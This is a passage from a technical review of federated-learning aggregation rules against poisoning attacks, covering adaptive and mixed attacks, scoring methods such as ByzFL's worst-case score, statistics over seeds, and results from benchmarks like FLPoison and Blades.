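Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 with 200 clients, up to 10% of them malicious. Gaussian noise, label flipping and ALIE did little damage to the four rules or the random mixtures. Attacks tailored to particular rules did much more damage, and the secret mixture withstood them better than a known rule or a known set of rules. This is direct evidence that a fixed list of attacks can make rules look equally good when tailored attacks would show differences between them. The best version of the secret server also used a small clean dataset to favour some rules over others, so that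 data may explain part of its advantage.

Secrecy may not last, because clients receive a new global model after each round. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) describes an attacker that uses this kind of feedback to work out whether the server accepted its last contribution, then adjusts the balance between harm and camouflage in the next one. This made poisoning considerably more successful against nine robust defences.

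Evaluators are therefore safer assuming that attackers know the rule. Hospitals that set up a federation together, for example, would probably agree on the rule, so each would know it. Assuming that attackers can see every honest update is a stronger assumption, since clients normally send their updates only to the server. Reporting results with and without that access would show how much a rule's failure depends on it.

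### Attackers who mix or switch attacks

In most tests, all the attackers also use the same attack from the first round to the last. Yue and colleagues split the attackers into two equal groups with different attacks, and in a separate test they switched attacks between rounds. They used 30 clients and non-IID data.

Mixing attacks can defeat a rule that withstands each attack separately. FreqFed converts updates into frequencies, as in image compression, groups them into clusters, and keeps the largest. It resisted IPM and Neurotoxin, a backdoor attack that changes parameters the honest clients rarely update, when each was used separately. Its clustering failed when half the attackers used IPM and the other half used Neurotoxin.

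But mixed attacks are not always stronger. Balance, a rule that compares each update with one the server computes on its own data, lost more than 40 points to Neurotoxin alone and less than 40 when half the attackers used a different attack. One likely reason is that half as many clients were then running Neurotoxin, the attack to which Balance was most vulnerable.

No existing rule was best in every case, so Yue and colleagues built hybrids. In one, the server applies several rules in each round and keeps the result with the lowest error on 100 clean examples. This hybrid lost less than 10 points on average across the attacks, even when 30% to 50% of the clients were malicious. They then designed a new attack, Trapsetter, which did 5% to 15% more damage than the existing ones and also worked against the hybrids. A fixed set of attacks can therefore miss a stronger one, even if it includes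 mixed and changing attacks.

### The case for a fixed list

Tailored attacks also have disadvantages. Someone has to design one for each new rule, whereas another laboratory can easily repeat a fixed attack with a stated strength. Tailored attacks can also take much longer to run. In Zhang and colleagues' timing test on a small MNIST network, ALIE and IPM added little to the training time, but the Fang attack took 97 times as long as normal training.

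A fixed list also tests every rule against the same attacks, whereas the strength of a tailored attack depends on the effort put into designing it. Yang and colleagues found FLDetector too difficult to attack directly because it uses information from earlier rounds. Khan and colleagues published such an attack the following year. In the meantime, FLDetector had a better record against tailored attacks than the trimmed mean, partly because the trimmed mean is much easier to analyse. Requiring tailored attacks can therefore favour complicated rules. Researchers also have little incentive to attack their own rule as hard as a rival would.

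Simple attacks are worth keeping because they resemble ordinary faults, such as a broken device that sends noise or a hospital that mislabels its images. They can also expose failures that subtle attacks don't. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, the geometric median failed only against IPM with long vectors and bit flipping.

Khan and colleagues recommend testing with both strong published attacks and tailored ones. A benchmark can combine the advantages of both by fixing the procedure for finding an attack and letting the attack vary. The searched versions of ALIE and IPM in González and colleagues' library do this, so each rule can be tested against an attack adjusted to it, with the same number of trials for every rule.

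Such a search varies only the strength of a known attack. It would not have found the attack on FLDetector, which depends on copying the server's prediction, and it cannot test the effect of clients reporting false losses. If a rule uses information beyond the current updates, such as past updates, reported losses or a reference vector, its test should include an attack on that information.

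## How should robustness be scored?

Each training run produces a series of test accuracies. The sample file that comes with González and colleagues' library sets 800 steps with an evaluation every 50, which gives about 16 accuracies per run. The experimenter repeats the run for every attack and seed. To rank the rules, experimenters must reduce these accuracies to one number per rule. The table lists the usual ways to do this.

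| Score | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy under attack | Test accuracy after the last round | One bad last round can distort it |
| Best accuracy during training | Highest test accuracy at any evaluation | Ignores a later collapse |
| Drop from clean accuracy | The rule's accuracy without an attack, minus its accuracy under attack | Favours rules that are poor to begin with |
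| Drop from undefended clean training | Plain averaging's accuracy without an attack, minus the rule's accuracy under attack | Mixes the cost of the rule with the damage from the attack |
| Average over attacks | Mean of the rule's accuracies under all attacks | Can conceal a total failure |
| Worst case over attacks | Lowest of those accuracies | Rests on a single attack |

The two kinds of drop can rank rules in opposite orders. Suppose plain averaging reaches 72% accuracy without an attack, while rule A falls from 70% to 60% under attack and rule B falls from 55% to 52%. B looks better if the drop is measured from each rule's own accuracy without an attack (3 points against 10), but A looks better if it is measured from plain averaging's 72% (12 points against 20). A server that never changed the model would score perfectly on the first measure, because its accuracy would stay at the level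 of random guessing under any attack. Centered clipping with a radius of 0.1 came close to this in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, where it reached only 12% without an attack.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness*, call the drop in accuracy under attack "Accuracy Decline Impact". They measure it from the accuracy of undefended training without an attack, using FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that discourages clients from moving far from the global model. On CIFAR-10, this baseline was 67.2%. DnC reached 58.4% when 40% of clients had partly mislabelled data, so its decline was 8.8 points. Since every rule's accuracy is subtracted from the same 67.2%, the decline ranks the rules in the same order as accuracy under attack. It is useful mainly for comparing datasets of different difficulty.

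The decline from undefended training is the sum of two losses:

$$A_{\text{mean}}^{\text{clean}}-A_F^{\text{attack}}=\big(A_{\text{mean}}^{\text{clean}}-A_F^{\text{clean}}\big)+\big(A_F^{\text{clean}}-A_F^{\text{attack}}\big),$$

where A is accuracy and F is the rule. A federation pays the first loss all the time and the second only when someone attacks, so a federation that expects few attacks should care most about the first. The first loss can be large. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with two attackers among 25 clients, Krum reached only 52.6% under Gaussian noise, while the geometric median reached 72.0%. Krum can usually reject such noise, so most of the gap probably comes from its discarding nearly all the honest updates. Only a run without attackers could confirm this.

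Some papers also score how well a rule identifies malicious clients. Parsa and colleagues count a client as detected if FedLAW gives it a weight of at most 0.0001. In one MNIST test with 20 malicious clients among 200, FedLAW detected 70% of them, and its overall detection accuracy was 94%. Flagging no clients would have given an accuracy of 90%, since 180 of the 200 were not malicious. Detection scores don't apply to the median or the trimmed mean, which discard individual values rather than whole clients.

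### ByzFL's worst-case score

González and colleagues' library, ByzFL, fills its heatmaps with a score called worst-case maximal accuracy. For each combination of f and data division, the software:

1. trains a model under every attack in the user's configuration file,
2. takes the highest test accuracy that each run reached at any evaluation,
3. reports the lowest of these maxima over the attacks.

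Consider two invented rules, each tested against two attacks.

| Run | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A, attack 1 | 85% | 92% | 60% | 10% | 92% |
| Rule A, attack 2 | 80% | 88% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Rule B, attack 1 | 70% | 80% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Rule B, attack 2 | 75% | 82% | 86% | 87% | 87% |

Rule A ranks above rule B, with a score of 91% against 85%, even though attack 1 eventually makes the model trained with A useless. If the score used final accuracy, A would get 10% and B would still get 85%.

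Taking the minimum over attacks prevents a rule from making up for a failure against one attack by doing well against five easy ones. Taking the best round makes the score depend less on where training happened to stop, since accuracy can dip briefly and recover, as it did in the small run shown in ByzFL's documentation.

A real server, though, would need clean test data to know which round was best and stop there. Scoring by the maximum also favors rules whose accuracy is unstable. Suppose one rule's accuracy stays within half a point of 90%, while another's fluctuates around 88% with a standard deviation of four points. If the fluctuations are independent, the best of 16 evaluations will be about 95% for the second rule and at most 90.5% for the first. Allouah and colleagues scored their MNIST experiments the same way, so the 79% they reported for the trimmed mean with NNM is also a best-round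 figure.

Averaging test accuracy over the last few evaluations would smooth out brief dips without hiding a lasting collapse. Alternatively, the experimenter could use separate validation data to choose the stopping round and report test accuracy at that round.

The score also depends on whether the maximum is taken before or after averaging over seeds, which González and colleagues don't specify. Suppose one run reaches 90% at step 400 and 50% at step 800, and a run with a different seed does the reverse. Averaging the two maxima gives 90%, but averaging the runs at each step and then taking the maximum gives 70%.

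Finally, a worst-case score covers only the attacks that were tested. Adding an attack can lower the score but never raise it, so experimenters who test more thoroughly will tend to report worse scores. Two papers' worst-case scores are comparable only if the papers used the same attacks at the same strengths.

### Average or worst case?

Wang and colleagues' results show how far these two scores can diverge. The table gives accuracy on MNIST with 20 clients, six of them Byzantine, and 60% of the data sorted by label.

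| Attack | Geometric median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 96.3% | 93.9% |
| ALIE | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| Bit flipping | 9.2% | 33.6% |
| IPM | 90.9% | 75.0% |
| Label flipping | 96.7% | 91.8% |
| Mimic | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| **Average** | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| **Worst case** | 9.2% | 33.6% |

The two rules score equally well on average, and both seem to work fairly well. But bit flipping, the worst case, ruins the model under either rule. The trimmed mean's 24-point lead there has little practical value, because a digit classifier that is right a third of the time is also useless.

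Here too, the ranking depends on which attacks are included. Without bit flipping, the geometric median would lead both on average (93.5% against 89.1%) and in the worst case (90.7% against 75.0%).

Which score to use depends on the threat. An equally weighted average fits an attacker who picks from the list at random, while the worst case fits one who knows which attack hurts the rule most. The latter is the safer assumption about a deliberate attacker. Hardware faults and labelling mistakes aren't targeted, so a federation worried mainly about accidents could weight each kind of fault by its expected frequency. Publishing the accuracy under every attack, as Wang and colleagues do, lets readers calculate whichever score suits them.

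### How much of a result is chance?

Two runs with identical settings can end very differently, because the initial model and the order of the training examples are random. Huang and colleagues fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce their results, but a single seed cannot show how much the results vary. In their MNIST tests on the more unequal data division, FLTrust reached 11.35% accuracy with 20% malicious clients and 78.7% with 40%. The lower figure is exactly the share of 1s in the MNIST test set, so the model evidently labelled every image a 1. Doubling the number of attackers is unlikely to have improved accuracy. Chance is a more plausible explanation, and repeated runs could have tested it.

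When some runs collapse and others don't, their average can be misleading. Wang and colleagues report an average of 66.0% for Krum under bit flipping with seven attackers among 20 clients, and a standard deviation of 48.6 points. These figures fit three runs, two at about 94% and one at about 10%, so no run would have been near 66%. One collapse in three runs is also too little data to estimate how often Krum collapses in this setting, since a 95% confidence interval for the rate extends from 1% to 91%.

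Parsa and colleagues used five runs. Under ALIE on MNIST with 40% malicious clients, Bulyan averaged 50.2% with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, while plain averaging reached 90.2% with almost no variation. The standard 95% confidence interval for Bulyan's mean runs from 9% to 92%, so plain averaging's score falls just inside it despite being 40 points higher. Their CIFAR-10 result under label flipping is much more certain, with FedLAW leading Bulyan by 8.3 points and an interval of roughly 6 to 11 points for that lead.

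Chance also biases the worst-case score downwards. Suppose a rule's true accuracy is 90% under each of six attacks, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of five points. If the experimenter averages three runs per attack, the lowest of the six averages will be about 86%. With 15 equally strong attacks, it will be about 85%. With six attacks but a standard deviation of one point, it would be about 89%. The bias nearly vanishes when one attack does far more damage than the others, as bit flipping does to the geometric median. Taking the maximum over rounds biases ByzFL's score upwards, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

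An experimenter can avoid the downward bias by using one set of seeds to find the most damaging attack and a fresh set to measure accuracy under it.

The next table shows how much certainty different numbers of seeds provide. The middle column assumes roughly bell-shaped results with a standard deviation of five points. The last column gives the collapse rate at which there is still a 5% chance of seeing no collapse.

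| Seeds | 95% interval around the mean | Collapse rate that could go unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±12.4 points | 63% |
| 5 | ±6.2 points | 45% |
| 10 | ±3.6 points | 26% |
| 20 | ±2.3 points | 14% |

Three seeds per rule, the number in ByzFL's sample file, are too few for most rankings. If two rules are equally good, there is still a one in ten chance that all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other, counting both directions. With four runs each, the chance drops to about 3%.

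Experimenters can detect smaller differences between rules with the same number of runs by pairing the runs. For each seed, they give every rule the same initial model, data division and malicious clients, then calculate the difference between two rules' scores. They then compute a confidence interval for the average difference across seeds. If the differences have a standard deviation of five points, four seeds are enough to establish a gap of ten points, but a three-point gap takes about 14. With 14 seeds, the sample file would require 672 runs instead of 144. Using the extra seeds only for rules with similar scores and the attacks that hurt them most would require fewer runs.

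A confidence interval reflects only what varied between the runs. If every seed uses the same split of the data and the same malicious clients, the result may not hold for another split. Comparing many rules also produces false winners. Seven rules form 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, about one pair would appear to differ at the 95% level. A full ranking therefore needs a confidence level of about 99.8% for each pair.

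### Clients and classes

Overall accuracy can stay high while the model fails for particular clients. Khan and colleagues examined this with the trimmed mean on FEMNIST with 300 clients. Overall accuracy was 82% without an attack and 66% under the Fang attack. Individual clients' accuracies varied widely around the overall figure without an attack, and most fell below it under attack.

Most clients can have an accuracy below the overall figure, because clients with more test images count for more. If nine clients with 20 test images each have an accuracy of 50%, and a tenth with 220 has 80%, the overall accuracy is 66.5%.

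Some of the variation between clients is probably sampling noise. FEMNIST has about 200 images per client. If a tenth of them are used for testing, each client is tested on about 20 images. At a true accuracy of 66%, chance alone then gives the measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Reports of per-client results should therefore state how many test images each client has. They could also give the 10th percentile of client accuracy, which is more stable than the lowest result.

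A measure of spread is not enough alone. Huang and colleagues define "Performance Deviation" as the standard deviation of accuracy across test sets, but a model that did equally badly on every test set would get a perfect score of zero. Their printed values also appear to be variances. They report 7.90 for a method whose accuracy on four collections of digit images ranged from 18% to 97%, although the standard deviation is 28 points.

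The same problem arises with classes. Khan and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, then repeated the experiment after removing 90% of the training images from every class except one. The table compares overall accuracy with the average of the ten per-class accuracies.

| Training data | Measure | No attack | Fang attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | Overall and per-class average | 70.8% | 42.7% |
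| Imbalanced | Overall | 68% | 48% |
| Imbalanced | Per-class average | 52% | 27% |

The attacked model had higher overall accuracy with imbalanced data than with balanced data, but its per-class average was much lower. The large class dominates overall accuracy, and the model's accuracy on that class under attack was 64.3% with imbalanced data, compared with 17.3% with balanced data. In a hospital federation, a model could similarly keep a good overall score by recognising a common condition while missing the rare ones.

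Absolute and relative drops also rank the two cases differently here. The per-class average fell by 28 points with balanced data and 25 with imbalanced data, but those drops were 40% and 48% of the starting accuracy.

Reporting these results takes little extra work. ByzFL's sample file already sets the software to store results for each client, although the heatmaps do not use them.

### Running time and memory

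An accurate rule may still be too slow or need too much memory for the server. Plain averaging processes each parameter value from each client once and stores only a running total. The median has to compare all the clients' values for each parameter, so a simple implementation keeps every update in memory. For 1,000 clients and a model with 8 billion parameters, that takes 16 terabytes at 16 bits per number.

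The geometric median and TQ go through the updates repeatedly, and Wang and colleagues used ten passes for each. Krum and NNM need the distance between every pair of updates. Going from 20 clients to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 190 to 499,500, which means about 2,600 times as much work. The computation for all these rules also grows in proportion to the model's size. For 20 hospitals and a small network, aggregation time hardly matters, because local training takes far longer.

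Published formulas for how much computation an aggregation rule needs can leave out the largest part. Parsa and colleagues give the number of operations for the step in which FedLAW adjusts its weights to meet its constraints. That number depends on how many clients there are but not on the size of the model, and is roughly 15,000 with 200 clients, 120 of them kept. But preparing the input for this step takes two passes over all the clients' gradients, or about 400 million multiplications for a model with a million parameters. Running times measured for several client counts and model sizes would reflect all of the computation.

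Storage can be the limiting factor for defences that use past updates. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes to keep every client's updates for FedRecover over 1,000 rounds on MNIST. They had 100 clients, so each update took only about 2 megabytes. A model 100 times larger would need about 20 terabytes.

Comparing methods that use the same amount of communication can also change whether a defence seems worth using. In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, FedRecover repaired a poisoned model to about 76% accuracy while using exact client updates in only a fifth of the rounds. Retraining from scratch with only the honest clients, for the same 40 rounds of communication, reached about 80%.

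## Which rules do best when all are tested alike?

Three large benchmarks test many rules under the same attacks, data and training settings. Teams with some members in common built two of them, and each of those two includes a rule that its own team designed. Using the same settings for every rule can also make a test unfair, because a single corruption fraction or default parameter can suit some rules and make others fail.

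### Eight rules in 2023

Li, Ngai and Voigt ran the earliest of the three studies in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*. They simulated 20 clients, five of them Byzantine, and all 20 took part in every round. The clients trained a two-layer network on MNIST and a small transformer on CIFAR-10, for 6,000 rounds with FedSGD or 600 rounds with FedAvg and 50 local steps. The data were either IID or followed a Dirichlet split with α = 0.1. The attacks were noise, sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE, and IPM with ε = 0.5 and ε = 100.

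The table averages their published accuracies over these six attacks and both training algorithms. Clustering groups the updates by direction and averages the larger group. ClippedClustering, the team's own rule, first shortens long updates to the median length seen so far, then applies Clustering. The eighth rule, AutoGM, is a weighted geometric median, and its results were mostly similar to those of the ordinary geometric median.

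| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 61.2% | 51.7% | 41.5% | 33.4% |
| Krum | 95.1% | 73.2% | 60.8% | 18.2% |
| Geometric median | 93.9% | 56.4% | 52.3% | 17.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.4% | 65.8% | 55.1% | 23.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.7% | 71.9% | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| Centered clipping | 60.2% | 57.1% | 37.4% | 32.8% |
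| Clustering | 61.0% | 51.2% | 48.1% | 32.9% |
| ClippedClustering | 96.9% | 83.8% | 71.5% | 42.4% |

Krum, the two medians and the trimmed mean all beat plain averaging by a wide margin on IID data, but plain averaging beat all of them on non-IID CIFAR-10 data. Even there, its average accuracy of 33% doesn't describe a usable model. With FedSGD, plain averaging kept 79% accuracy under weak IPM and 68% under label flipping, but dropped to 10%, the level of random guessing, under strong IPM, noise and ALIE.

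Some of the robust rules failed even without an attack. With FedSGD on non-IID CIFAR-10 data and no attackers, the plain mean reached 81% accuracy, while Krum and the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10%. The results of those two rules under attack in that setting therefore can't be used to judge the attacks.

The trimmed mean also reached 81% there, but this does not show that trimming is harmless on non-IID data, because the software evidently trimmed as many values as there were attackers, and here there were none. On MNIST without attackers, the trimmed mean's accuracy equals the plain mean's to two decimal places in all four settings.

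Centered clipping has a similar problem. With FedSGD on IID MNIST data, it scored within 0.01 points of the plain mean in five of seven tests, so the clipping radius must have been too large to affect most updates. Its poor results are therefore evidence only against that radius.

The geometric median's results are suspicious too. Without attackers, it reached only 63% accuracy on IID CIFAR-10 data with FedSGD, close to Krum's 67% and far below the plain mean's 82%. If honest updates are spread evenly around their mean, their geometric median lies close to it and should perform about as well. Li, Ngai and Voigt suggest that the rule tends to select a single update. That would be true of an implementation that returns one client's update, like the "GeoMed" of García-Márquez and colleagues, but not of the formula that Li and colleagues print.

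ClippedClustering has the highest average in every column, but not always the highest minimum. On IID CIFAR-10 data with FedAvg, its lowest accuracy over the six attacks was 63.1%, compared with 65.0% for the coordinate-wise median. The table gives one accuracy per setting and no spread between runs, so a gap of two points could be due to chance.

The team also designed an attack on its own rule. The malicious clients send updates that are just close enough to the largest honest cluster to join it, but point as far as possible from the honest mean. Training with FedSGD on non-IID data diverged when 15% of clients were malicious. In one such MNIST run, the loss rose to the plot's limit of 100,000 while accuracy was still 92%, so accuracy alone would not have shown the failure.

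### Six rules in Blades

Li and colleagues ran a broader main comparison in Blades, a study of about 1,500 runs in total. They used 60 clients on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied the malicious share from 0% to 40%. They also used UCI-HAR, a set of smartphone sensor readings from 30 volunteers who walked, sat or lay down, with each volunteer as one client. The rules tested were the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, DnC, SignGuard and ClippedClustering.

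In these tests, several attacks seriously damaged the three older rules. The three newer rules, which combine several techniques, held up better, but each still had weaknesses. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, DnC withstood Min-Max but not ALIE. SignGuard stopped the standard versions of both attacks, but failed when the attackers reversed half of the signs while keeping the overall share of positive signs unchanged. ClippedClustering did best with FedAvg, losing little accuracy under most attacks.

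This comparison tested SignGuard harder than ClippedClustering. SignGuard faced an attack designed to get past it, but the six attacks in Blades do not include the one that the same team had already designed against ClippedClustering.

Bucketing and centered clipping did worse than these rules, though Li and colleagues give no figures for either. Plain averaging is not one of the six rules, but it did better than the robust rules in their momentum experiment under ALIE.

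### Seventeen defences in FLPoison

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest comparison, testing 17 defences against 15 attacks in 2,040 settings. Of these, 1,088 involve the eight untargeted attacks on updates. Clients trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with FedSGD or FedOpt. The data were IID or followed a Dirichlet split with α = 0.5.

The table gives the main aggregation rules' average accuracy under the untargeted attacks. It also includes FLAME, a backdoor defence that also did well against them. The published averages appear to include the run without an attack as a ninth case, which slightly raises every figure.

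| Rule | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | MNIST, all | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | CIFAR-10, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 94.4% | 89.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 70.1% | 72.0% |
| DnC | 96.4% | 70.3% | 83.3% | 75.9% | 63.9% | 69.8% |
| FLAME | 90.2% | 63.0% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 59.9% | 67.4% |
| SignGuard | 83.9% | 64.5% | 74.2% | 72.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 88.9% | 56.0% | 72.5% | 71.6% | 66.0% | 68.8% |
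| Centered clipping | 79.0% | 54.6% | 66.8% | 64.7% | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| Plain mean | 73.2% | 51.8% | 62.4% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 57.2% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 74.0% | 45.1% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 73.9% | 44.3% | 59.1% | 63.4% | 60.2% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 71.2% | 45.7% | 58.4% | 69.8% | 50.7% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.9% | 46.5% | 57.2% | 70.4% | 58.8% | 64.6% |
| Bulyan | 67.6% | 45.3% | 56.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 63.0% |
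| Bucketing with Krum | 49.0% | 28.0% | 38.5% | 47.7% | 34.5% | 41.1% |

### Why robust rules fell below the plain mean on MNIST

Six of the robust rules did worse than plain averaging on MNIST, where 24 of the 50 clients were malicious. This is too many for Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan. Krum here scores each update by summing its squared distances to its 24 nearest neighbours. If all 24 attackers send the same vector, each has 23 neighbours at distance zero, so its score is a single squared distance to an honest client, while an honest client's score is the sum of 24 squared distances. Krum therefore selects an attacker unless the malicious vector is more than about five times as far from the honest updates as they are from one another.

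Multi-Krum can do even worse. If it averages 26 updates, it selects the updates from all 24 attackers and two honest clients, so malicious updates make up 92% of the result, compared with 48% under plain averaging.

The geometric median formally tolerates at most 24 attackers among 50. Suppose the attackers' updates all lie far away in one direction, and the honest updates scatter evenly around their mean at a distance r. The geometric median then settles where the pull of the honest updates balances that of the attackers', which is 2.4r from the honest mean. With four attackers among 20, as in the CIFAR-10 tests, it moves only 0.26r. This fits the rule's results, which were three points below the plain mean on MNIST and almost ten above it on CIFAR-10.

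The trimmed mean probably scored low because of its default setting. If the software had removed 24 values from each end of every column, two would have been left, and their average is the median. The trimmed mean would then have scored about the same as the median, but it scored 13 points lower, so the software must have trimmed fewer values from each end than there were attackers.

A separate test by Zhang and colleagues supports the explanation that the share of malicious clients was the cause. They varied this share on MNIST under noise, sign flipping and the Fang attack. As it rose from 10% to 48%, Krum's average accuracy fell by about 35%, while DnC's and FLTrust's fell by about 1%.

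### What clean server data buys

FLTrust had the highest overall average on both datasets, but its lead came entirely from non-IID data. On IID data, DnC, which uses no clean data, beat it by about two points on both. On non-IID data, FLTrust led DnC by 19 points on MNIST and six on CIFAR-10.

This pattern is expected if the clean data explain the difference. The server's dataset comes from the same distribution as the clients' combined data, so its update is a rough guide to what the whole federation should learn. No single client's update can serve as that guide when the data are strongly non-IID. FLTrust also doesn't need an honest majority, which helps when 48% of the clients are malicious.

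A server with clean data could also train on that data alone. The benchmark has no result for this, so it's unclear how much of FLTrust's 92% on MNIST comes from the clients. A server without clean data can't use FLTrust, so the relevant comparison for it starts with DnC.

### Unequal data and other goals

Every rule in the table lost accuracy on non-IID data, and on MNIST all but FLTrust lost about 20 points or more. The differences between kinds of rules are clearest on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, where only four of the 20 clients were malicious, few enough to satisfy even Bulyan's condition. Krum (43.9%), Bulyan (43.3%), SignGuard (44.5%) and Multi-Krum (46.0%) still did worse than plain averaging (51.1%), and DnC was barely better (52.3%). The geometric median (63.4%), the coordinate-wise median (61.0%) and the trimmed mean (56.1%) did better than all of these.

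The rules that scored lowest discard whole clients, so the model can't learn from those clients' unusual data. The other rules let every client keep some influence. The rules that discard clients did much better when clients took several local steps per round. With FedOpt, on the same non-IID data, DnC reached 75.4%, SignGuard 72.8% and Multi-Krum 71.5%, all ahead of the median at 71.0%.

The ranking also changes with the attackers' goal. Zhang and colleagues tested the same rules against one targeted label-flipping attack and six backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the attackers caused the misclassification they wanted on average 8.6% of the time under Multi-Krum, 9.0% under Krum, 11.3% under Bulyan, 46.3% under FLTrust and 54.5% under the median. Attackers who plant a backdoor train on real images and often enlarge their updates, so a distance rule can probably reject those updates more easily than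 24 identical updates close to the honest mean.

DnC is accurate but also slow. In a timing test on MNIST, it took 735 times as long as plain averaging, while most of the simpler robust rules took between 15 and 53 times as long.

### Does pre-aggregation help every rule?

None of the three benchmarks includes nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) or adaptive clipping, so the evidence on pre-aggregation comes from other work. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (2024) concludes that pre-aggregation improves most robust rules in theory and in practice, and adds that NNM takes more computation than bucketing.

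The clearest comparison of several rules is still the small MNIST experiment by Allouah and colleagues. Adding NNM shrank the gap in worst-case accuracy between the best and worst of their four rules from 48 points to 9, so NNM mattered more there than the choice of rule. An independent team could easily repeat the experiment on a harder dataset.

Bucketing came last in FLPoison, but those tests had too many attackers for Krum to work reliably on the buckets. Karimireddy and colleagues' proof that Krum with bucketing is robust applies only when less than a quarter of clients are malicious, and it limits the bucket size to a quarter divided by the malicious share. With 5% malicious clients, the proof allows buckets of four. With 10%, the limit is two, and with 20%, the share in the CIFAR-10 tests, the proof allows no bucketing. In the MNIST tests, 24 of the 50 clients were attackers, so only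 about a quarter of buckets of two would contain no attacker.

### Can old rules do the job with some help?

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, argue that researchers should strengthen the trimmed mean and the median instead of inventing replacements. Their method, FoundationFL, works much like a pre-aggregation step. In each round, the server

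1. records the largest and smallest value that any client sent in each coordinate, which gives two extreme vectors,
2. scores each client by the distance from its update to the nearer of these two vectors,
3. takes the update with the highest score and adds n/2 copies of it to the clients' updates,
4. applies the trimmed mean or the median to the enlarged set.

They tested it on six datasets with 20% malicious clients. The next table gives the lowest accuracy over six untargeted attacks: label flipping, noise, two versions of the Fang attack, Min-Max and Min-Sum. HAR contains the same kind of phone data as in Blades. Purchase contains shopping records in 100 categories, and the task in CelebA is to tell whether the person in a photograph is smiling.

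| Dataset | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean with copies | Median | Median with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10% | 73% | 95% | 77% | 93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 62% | 53% | 80% | 65% | 79% |
| HAR | 62% | 74% | 91% | 83% | 91% |
| Purchase | 28% | 53% | 78% | 51% | 76% |
| CelebA | 43% | 44% | 75% | 53% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17% | 21% | 75% | 16% | 75% |

With the copies, accuracy under the worst of these attacks was at most seven points below that of plain averaging with no attack. Without them, the rules did much worse, and on Fashion-MNIST the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy under attack was below that of plain averaging. When the server replaced the copies with random draws from a normal distribution fitted to the clients' updates, accuracy on MNIST fell to about 10% under several attacks.

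But the improved median no longer works much like a median. With 50 copies of one client's update added to the updates from 100 clients, the median of each coordinate is the copied value if that value lies in the middle half of the clients' values. Otherwise, it is the nearest value at the edge of that half. The rule in effect selects one client, as Krum does, and then corrects that client's most extreme coordinates. The results are therefore better evidence for a new selection rule than for the original median.

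Attackers can also exploit the selection. Suppose 80 honest clients send values between −1 and 1 in every coordinate, one attacker sends −1,000 and 19 attackers send −500. The extreme values are about 1 and −1,000. Every honest value is within 2 of the nearer extreme, while −500 is 500 from its nearer extreme, −1,000. The server therefore selects −500 and adds 50 copies. A trimmed mean with f = 20 then removes the 20 lowest and 20 highest values, which leaves 50 values of −500 and gives a result of about −227. Without the copies, the same trimmed mean would have removed every attacker's value and returned a result between −1 and 1.

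The median survives this attack, but it moves from the 30th or 31st lowest honest value to the fifth or sixth. Blanchard and colleagues designed Krum in response to a similar trick, in which one attacker sends a distant vector so that an accomplice's vector looks central.

The convergence theorem for FoundationFL does not rule this out, because it assumes that the server computes the added updates from clean data. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues ran 12 attacks, two of them adaptive, but none was designed to control which update the server copies. When the server used only the selected update in one of their tests, accuracy on MNIST fell to 9% under the version of the Fang attack aimed at Krum, a result that hints at this weakness.

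*LiBRA* (2026) tries to improve Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan by replacing the distance between clients' parameters with one based on their models' outputs. In tests with backdoors and label flipping, the original Krum and Multi-Krum already kept out both attackers in every round examined, so the new distance could not improve on this. The original Bulyan let in at least one attacker in 24 of 90 rounds under a backdoor triggered by a single pixel, and the new distance reduced this to zero.

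### The newest rules in their own tests

Researchers who introduce a new rule have a reason to show it winning, but less reason to favour one older rule over another. Their results are therefore more useful for comparing the older rules with each other and with plain averaging.

*Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) introduces FedTether and tests it under the ALIE attack. With four attackers among ten clients on CIFAR-10, FedTether reached 56.6% accuracy, the median 31.8% and Multi-Krum 14.8%. FedTether's accuracy on this dataset was almost the same as that of plain averaging, which has no defence, at every number of attackers. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and with three attackers, FedTether reached 35.3%, plain averaging 35.5%, the median 23.4% and Multi-Krum 20.2%. Under this attack, FedTether avoided the accuracy loss caused by the median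 and Multi-Krum but didn't improve on plain averaging. Krum's condition requires at least 11 clients for four attackers, so the CIFAR-10 test had one client too few for Multi-Krum.

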